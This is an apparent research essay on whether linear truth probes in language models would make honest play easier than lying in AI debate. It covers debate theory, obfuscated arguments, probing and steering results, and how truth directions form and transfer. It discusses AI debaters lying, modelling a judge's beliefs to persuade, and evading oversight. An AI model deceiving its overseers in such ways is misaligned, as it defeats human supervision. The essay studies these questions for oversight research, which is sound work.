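# Whether linear truth representations in language models favor honest debaters

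## Why truth probes might bear on AI debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI debaters argue over a question, a weaker judge decides who argued better, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it to deal with a practical difficulty. Ordinary training from human feedback needs a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and for hard enough questions no such person may exist. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a round-robin discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps that apart from debate before a judge, which is the version meant for oversight.)

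Research on the internal states of language models has found that, in some models, true and false statements produce measurably different states, and the difference is regular enough for a very simple formula to detect. This suggests a reason for optimism about debate. If a model already represents what is true, an honest debater can use that representation to answer, while a dishonest one has to argue against it. Honesty would then be the easier strategy, and training might settle on it.

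### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximizes its own probability of winning. The reward does not measure honesty directly. Irving and colleagues had no prior definition of honesty to build into it, so the design relies on each debater to expose the other's falsehoods.

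The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The full case for either destination is a tree of points and counterpoints far too big to show anyone, but the debate takes a single branch of it, which a judge can follow.

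To study debate in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Perfectly played debates before such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, suppose Alice claims a total for the primes up to some enormous number, and also a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after enough splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Bob can beat any false total this way, provided that he knows at each split which half is wrong.

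Whether any of this carries over to real judges and networks depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that lies need further lies to support them. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, the judge cannot, and one debater claims it shows a dog. If he explains away the cat's green eye as a blade of grass, he then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can get close to this equilibrium.

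The one machine experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. A search algorithm chose the moves for both players, so the result is about the game and doesn't show whether a trained network would find it easier to be honest or to lie.

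In the full proposal, the same network plays both sides. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also gives both debaters the same learned knowledge. Irving and colleagues considered also giving each debater access to the other's internal states from earlier turns, which they thought would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater needs only to know that a claim is false to discover a lie, but refuting it requires a reason that the judge can follow.

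In the 2018 design, debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody has to lie. Experiments usually do force debaters to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that most experiments assign sides on questions with known answers, so lying comes to mean defending the answer labeled wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid debaters to concede. Other set-ups fall in between. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge rules on Alice's own solution to a problem, and Bob wins if it is incorrect. For truth probes, an honest debater is one that asserts only what it represents as true and concedes or attacks accordingly. A debater with the correct side may not be honest in this sense, because it may represent the correct answer as false.

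The best-known obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know that there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that a developer might one day make for the safety of an AI research agent trained by debate. That case depends on honesty being the best strategy in the game. Under the classic rules, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force at least a draw, and then the reward no longer favors honesty. The theory shows that such arguments exist, but not how often trained debaters would come up with them. If honest play is easier for a network, perhaps they seldom would.

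### Probes, AUROC and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel, where each component reads from the stream, performs a computation, and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

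A linear probe is a separate and much simpler classifier that researchers train on those activations. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and sums the results to get a score. To train a probe for truth, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence. One of their probes uses only the vector from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Such a vector is called a truth direction, the direction in activation space along which a probe separates true statements from false ones.

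A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, picture a model whose activations have only two dimensions. With invented numbers, four statements might look like this:

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Toronto is in Canada (true) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (0, 3) | 0 |
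| Chicago is in Canada (false) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The true statements average (2.5, 2) and the false ones (0.5, 2), so the truth direction is (2, 0). A statement's score is twice its first number, and the second number, which might encode something about geography, does not affect it. Any cut-off between 2 and 4 sorts all four statements correctly.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. In the table it is 1, because both true statements score higher than both false ones. If the same probe scored two new true statements 5 and 1 and two new false ones 2 and 0, three of the four true-false pairs would be in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that finds no difference between true and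 false statements scores about 0.5, the chance level. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe still separates the two groups but tends to score false statements higher.

Steering changes activations instead of only reading them. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the experimenter replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the chosen direction and α sets the strength, then runs the rest of the network on the result. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) to the activation for "Hanoi is in Poland" moves it to (2, 3), which scores 4, the same as the true statement about Tokyo. If the model then answers as though Hanoi were in Poland, the direction has some influence on the model's behavior.

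### Truth directions and truth variables

Researchers build the probe, and the model itself may never compute anything like the probe's score. This concern predates research on truth probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and urges caution in drawing conclusions from its presence. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) asks whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and notes that early work largely assumed it does. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can succeed even on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

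A truth direction is something a probe can find, while a truth variable is a hypothesized internal quantity that tracks truth across topics and that the model uses to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree, come close to defining a truth variable. The representation should be accurate on statements the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its score and negating it reverses the score. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it, in a role suited to belief, to determine its output.

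A linear probe can classify statements as true or false accurately even if steering along its direction has little effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark used directions computed from statements about cities to alter LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, such as whether "fruta" means "goat". They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means that steering changed nothing and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The difference-in-averages direction reached 0.77. A direction from logistic regression, another standard way to fit a linear probe, reached only 0.13, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

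A direction can influence a model's output without representing truth. One that the same researchers computed from likely and unlikely nonfactual text reached 0.70 on the same test, perhaps because the true statements in that vocabulary set are also the probable ones. Controls help with this problem. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), for example, compares its steering vectors with others of equal length, including random ones, to check that an effect comes from the particular direction. Even a well-controlled result of this kind concerns a model labeling statements true or false, and a direction that governs labeling might have little effect on how a model debates.

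### From truth probes to honest debaters in seven steps

The inference from truth probes to honest debaters needs a chain of claims, each of which could fail even if those before it hold.

1. Models have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, take it from earlier probing studies that they do, and ask how such a structure comes about. A model could also encode truth in some tangled form that no linear probe detects, but then there would be less reason to think that the network can read it cheaply.

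2. One direction serves across topics and tasks. A debate can pass from chemistry to arithmetic to the meaning of a contract in a few turns. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement uniformity, and a direction that flips its sign when the subject changes does not meet it. A debater with a patchwork of local directions would have the further problem of knowing which one applies.

3. The direction tracks truth and not human belief. Researchers train probes on statements that people can label with confidence, and people mostly believe the true ones. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". A probe might instead have found a human simulator, an internal process that predicts what a person would believe or say. For debate this would be an awkward discovery, because a good prediction of what the judge will believe is just what a persuasive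 liar needs.

4. It holds when the model argues an assigned side. Many probing datasets consist of short, isolated statements. A debater works under an instruction to win, with pages of its own advocacy in view, and under those conditions the direction might survive, fade, or come to mark whatever the debater's own side asserts.

5. Using it makes honest play cheaper. Here the inference passes from a truth direction to a truth variable, and it needs more than the existence of one. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model bent on deceiving will also do a better job with more true beliefs. If a truth variable helps both kinds of debater, what counts is the difference between the cost of honesty and the cost of lying.

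6. Training preserves that link. The reward depends on the judge's verdict alone, so many rounds of training could strengthen a debater's reliance on the truth variable, leave it as it was, or replace it with whatever wins. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle of this sort, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies, and one of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

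7. It informs the debater about the step on which the debate turns. In the prime-counting game Bob gets nowhere by knowing that the total is false; he has to say which half. An obfuscated argument puts an honest debater in the same position, with many steps that each look about as sound as the next. A truth variable would help there if it registered the falsity of the one bad step. If it registers only that the conclusion is false, the honest debater knows that its opponent is wrong and still cannot show the judge where.

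## How a linear truth direction is found and why one forms

Researchers can fit a truth direction to a model's activations in several ways. Most of the early evidence comes from three: the difference of class means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. The choice matters because two of the LLaMA-2 probes classified about equally well but had very different effects when used for steering.

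### Three methods on one example

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, and the model reads two yes-or-no questions, each once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". In this example, with invented numbers, a true answer adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one adds (−1, 0). The last word has a larger effect, with "Yes" adding (2, 2) and "No" adding (−2, −2).

| Text | Truth | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic score | Activation minus the average for its last word |
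|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? Yes | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Is Paris in France? No | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| Is Lima in Japan? Yes | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| Is Lima in Japan? No | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Marks and Tegmark call their difference-in-averages method "mass-mean probing". In symbols, its direction is

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

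where μ₊ is the average activation for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). The probe converts the score θ·x into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ·x), using the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5. In the example θ points exactly along what truth contributes, and the probe still gets both answers about Lima wrong. "Yes" pushes up the first number too, so the false "Yes" scores 2 and the true "No" scores −2.

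Logistic regression searches for the weights *w* and offset *b* that make the known labels most probable. It minimizes the sum of −log σ(*w*·x + *b*) over the true statements and −log(1 − σ(*w*·x + *b*)) over the false ones. If a straight line can separate the two groups, as it can here, the direction of the weights approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which is (1, −1) in the example. The score is then the first number minus the second, so the effect of the last word cancels and the probe classifies all four texts correctly.

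Steering shows that the logistic probe, though it classifies better, is less accurate about what truth contributes to an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the false "Yes" about Lima moves it from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the position of the true "Yes" about Paris. Adding (1, −1) instead moves it to (2, 1). The logistic probe scores that point as true, but it matches no activation in the table because the step also halves the component for the word "Yes". Marks and Tegmark think that overlaps of this kind may be typical in deep networks.

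Mass-mean probing can also correct for the overlap when it classifies:

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together within each group. With a little random scatter added to the four points, so that Σ has an inverse, Σ⁻¹θ points almost exactly along (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the direction of Σ⁻¹θ when the two groups form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and data is unlimited. A researcher can therefore classify with Σ⁻¹θ and steer with θ. The averages also need little data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a difference of means from fifty labeled examples came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on the same number.

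Both methods need labels, which people may be unable to provide for the questions that motivate debate. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs only the questions. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS takes each question with "Yes" attached (x⁺) and with "No" attached (x⁻), and first subtracts from each activation the average for all texts with the same last word. In the example the averages are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and subtracting them leaves the last column of the table, where only truth remains. CCS then fits a probe p = σ(θ·x + *b*) that minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

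consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this condition, so the confidence loss is added to penalize it. With θ = (4, 0) and *b* = 0, the probe assigns probability 0.982 to "Yes" on the Paris question and 0.018 to "No". Its consistency loss is zero and its confidence loss is about 0.0003, compared with 0.25 for the probe that always outputs 0.5. A probe that gave both answers probability zero would have a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1.

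The direction (−4, 0) has the same loss as (4, 0) but reverses every true/false classification. CCS therefore separates the statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored whichever labeling was more accurate, and suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group without labels.

They tested the method on six models and ten datasets, from movie reviews to commonsense reasoning. Across five of the models, excluding one that had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS therefore found something closely related to truth, though a good deal less than the activations contained. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies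 a hidden assumption in the method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but it may be something else.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests only weakly that the model represents the truth while saying something else. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect when placed before the real one, so the unusual format may have lowered accuracy more than the falsehoods did. The CCS figures also come from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer,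 CCS accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, roughly as much as the accuracy of the direct answers.

### The early case for a truth direction

By 2023 several groups had trained truth probes, and critics had shown that some of them failed on simple statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by building cleaner datasets. The main ones follow fixed templates about the countries of cities, the English meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger or smaller. Others insert "not" into the city and Spanish statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". They chose the wrong country for each false city statement in proportion to how often that country appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country's name. They also tested the probes on three messier collections from earlier research.

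A language model is trained to predict probable text, so a probe that appears to detect truth might only detect probability. The negated statements help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across the negated Spanish statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likely and unlikely nonfactual text. These probes did well on the plain Spanish statements, where true sentences are also probable, but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. If the truth probes detected only probability, they should have failed on those datasets too.

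To find where in the network to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model from FALSE toward TRUE. The influential activations fell into three groups, at the city's name, at the last word of the statement and the period after it, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The position of the second group suggests that it summarizes the whole statement, and the probes use activations from there.

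A probe trained on one subject often worked on another. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95 percent accuracy, with all three methods of training the probe. "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" has no obvious surface feature in common with a correct translation. Probes transferred better in larger models and when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. Marks and Tegmark wrote in the abstract of their 2023 version that mass-mean probes generalize better than other kinds, but in the later version they claimed only that these probes generalize as well.

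In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. A feature such as "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, because it correlates with truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two datasets appeared to share a direction, which Marks and Tegmark took as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports further limits that depend on the layer, task and instruction.

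The steering experiments are the strongest early evidence because they show that the direction can affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from plain city statements and several other kinds of text. They added each direction to activations for false Spanish statements and subtracted it from activations for true ones. The table uses the same scale as before, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a full switch to the opposite label.

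| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
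| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean directions had much larger effects than the others in the smaller model, as the toy example would suggest. The gap was smaller in the larger model, and it disappeared for making the model treat true statements as false. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the Spanish statements better than probes trained on "larger than" alone. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, their mass-mean direction was much less effective at making the model treat false statements as true (0.26 against 0.71). Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

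Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) replicated the main intervention in *MURANO*. They rebuilt the mass-mean experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with their own software and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original.

### Why predicting text would produce a truth direction

During a language model's initial training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss does not directly measure truth, so a representation of truth will form only if it lowers the loss somewhere.

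Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a linear truth direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability when it predicts the word after "the Earth is". Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to recognize reliable and unreliable types of author from features such as an encyclopedic style. The co-occurrence hypothesis doesn't require true and false texts to differ in style.

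Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false claims cluster in real text, using 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true, certainly false or something less definite. Of the events marked certainly true or certainly false, 2.09 percent were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice that. This is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster, because the labels record how a text presents an event. An accurate report that a strike did not take place, for example, contains a "certainly false" event but no false statement.

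For the theoretical part of the argument, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The tokens *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ the text is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the text is false and both attributes are random. The model isn't given *T*, the variable for whether the text is true, but it can infer *T* by checking whether *y* is correct for *x*.

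Suppose the model has memorized all the correct attributes and must now predict *y′*. If it has worked out *T*, then in a true text it is certain of the answer and its loss is zero. In a false text it has to guess among all the attributes, and its loss is the logarithm of their number. A model that ignores *T* must hedge in both cases. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the rest. This costs it an extra −log ρ in every true text and an extra −log(1 − ρ) in every false one. When there are many attributes, the average saving from tracking *T* is therefore

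H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With logarithms to base 2, that is one bit per text when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80 percent are, and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The incentive is small but not zero when few texts are false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very small transformer could compute *T*. After the model reads "the capital of France" and then an attribute, its single attention layer adds the attribute it has memorized for that subject and subtracts the one it has just read. It also subtracts the subject and adds whichever subject the attribute really belongs to. In symbols, the layer contributes

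ζ = −α₁e(*x*) + α₂e(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) + β₁u(*g*(*x*)) − β₂u(*y*)

where e and u are vectors that stand for subjects and attributes, and the coefficients are positive. If the text gives "Paris", the two subject terms cancel and so do the two attribute terms. If it gives "Rome", all four remain. With every coefficient equal to 1, the squared length of ζ is 0 for the true sentence and 4 for the false one.

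At this point truth is encoded only in the length of a vector, which a linear probe cannot detect. Layer normalization then divides the activation by its length. Since the activation is shorter after a true sentence, its other components end up larger than they would after a false one. One of them is the prediction for *y′*, so the model becomes more confident in its memorized answer. Others start out the same in every text, but after normalization their size depends on whether the sentence was true, which a linear probe can detect. The proof shows that in the toy model, a linear probe can separate true from false at the first attribute only with normalization.

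When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model in full, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 percent true texts, it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty in both true and false texts. A probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, and then did so abruptly. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute in false texts. This order makes sense because a model cannot identify "Rome" as wrong before it has learned that "Paris" is right. The second phase came later when false texts were rarer, and it did not occur when there were none.

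Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers trained on English sentences. They took the sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, and paired true sentences with other true ones and false sentences with other false ones. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment shows how a truth direction can form within one subject but not why the same direction would work across several subjects.

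In these experiments, truth means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject, and the false alternatives are random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that much may depend on that randomness. Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50 percent share. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0 percent. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was 48.8 percent, slightly below half because of differences in length. Another consistent false rule left a mild preference for the correct solution, so consistency does not fully explain the results. Krestnikov measured outputs, not activations, but his results suggest that prediction favors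 truth mainly where falsehood is hard to predict.

### Checks in pretrained models

Real language models have many more layers than the toy model, and their training text is far messier. Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions of their hypothesis on Meta's Llama-3-8B. One was that false sentences should make the model less likely to complete the next sentence correctly, if it has learned that false statements tend to appear together. As predicted, the correct completion was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones.

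The other consequence is that if the truth direction carries the influence of the false context, pushing activations toward the "true" side should counteract it. In this model, the direction separated true from false sentences with over 95 percent accuracy in the middle and later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11, and correct completions tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found a related effect in four models, where moving a premise along a truth direction also partly moved a hypothesis that depended on it. Hypotheses also shifted in response to context that should have been irrelevant, so the models' handling of context is far from logical.

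To study the two phases, Ravfogel and colleagues examined publicly released snapshots of the model Pythia-6.9B from throughout its training. They gave each snapshot a factual sentence to complete after a context that was either all true or all false. The probe had to classify the context as true or false, and the entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after a false context than after a true one.

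| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The match with the toy model is loose. Memorization leads at first and then slows while the entropy gap keeps widening, but all three measures rise together for most of training, and there is no sudden second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because real training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so the large model must be doing something different from the toy calculation, or in addition to it. The incentive to track truth could still be the same.

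Other recent research fits the idea that a model must know the facts before it can form a useful truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in the small models it examined, the larger the share of facts a model cannot produce, the less a single direction captures of what a full linear probe can find. A debater arguing at the edge of its knowledge might therefore have a less useful truth direction when the judge most needs one. Further training does not reliably help models distinguish truth from plausibility either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models a series of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between going by what is true and going by what sounds true.

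The evidence for step 1 of the inference is good for short factual statements. Several methods find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, steering along it changes answers, and there is a plausible reason for it to form. That reason is less encouraging for debate. On the co-occurrence account, a model tracks truth because this helps it predict what a writer will say next, and after a falsehood the best prediction is often another falsehood. The truth variable in the toy model helps it continue unreliable text as much as reliable text. A debater halfway through a speech for a false answer is also continuing unreliable text, and a network trained only to predict text might use its truth direction to produce more falsehoods. Training for debate could change what the direction does. But none of these experiments trained a model to argue, so the existence of the direction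 is not yet evidence that a debater will use it to decide what to assert.

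## How far one truth direction carries across topics and tasks

A debater that relies on a truth direction needs it to keep working when the topic changes. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, but both datasets consist of short sentences that are easy to judge. Later researchers varied the grammar of the statements, the number of steps needed to check them, and the speaker's reason for making them.

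### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained only on affirmative statements failed on versions negated with "not". "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is not in India" depend on the same fact, so a model that represents the truth of one should also represent the truth of the other. Either the classifiers had learned something other than truth, or the models encode truth differently in affirmative and negated statements.

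Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation that uses two directions. They collected statements on six topics, such as the classes of animals and the home countries of inventors, and made a negated copy of each statement. They then approximated each statement's activation at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as

â = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose the vectors t_G and t_P to bring the approximations as close as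 possible to the real activations.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no way to separate the two vectors. In those statements *p* is always 1, so truth always contributes t_G + t_P, and a difference-in-averages probe points in that direction. In negated statements truth contributes t_G − t_P. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

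(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is the longer vector and gets them backwards if t_P is longer. With invented numbers, let μ be zero and t_G be (1, 0):

| t_P | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Score, false negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | −6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
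| (0, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

In all three rows, a probe along (1, 0) would classify every statement correctly, so the general direction exists even when the probe the researcher trained inverts.

In the real model, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation requires. German translations and statements joined with "and" or "or" did not add a third major direction. Bürger and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on affirmative and negated statements from all topics but one. It classified statements on the remaining topic with an average accuracy of 94.6 percent, which is good evidence that the probe generalizes to new topics.

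When Bürger and colleagues removed those two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore has features that track truth within one topic, in addition to the direction that works across several.

Bürger and colleagues worked at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model Bürger and colleagues used, and found that the relation between the two directions changes across layers. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on plain city statements classified other plain city statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

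At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12 they explained about 33 percent each, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. These three stages fit the equation and correspond to the three rows of the table. Bürger and colleagues had found that, at layer 12, a direction trained on affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated statements, as the middle row predicts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

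One suggested explanation is that the early probes detect surface features. A feature for whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same inversion, because it is high for both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". The model would then combine this association with the word "not" in its middle layers. A debater may therefore have a usable truth direction only after a certain depth, so its later layers could use it more easily than its earlier ones.

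Transfer also seems to depend on model capability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, which suggests that the failures in weaker models were due more to the models than to the probing method.

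The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer and probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. A probe on a later layer of the same model might have transferred to every topic, so some of the apparent effect of capability could be due to layer depth.

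### Statements that take several steps to check

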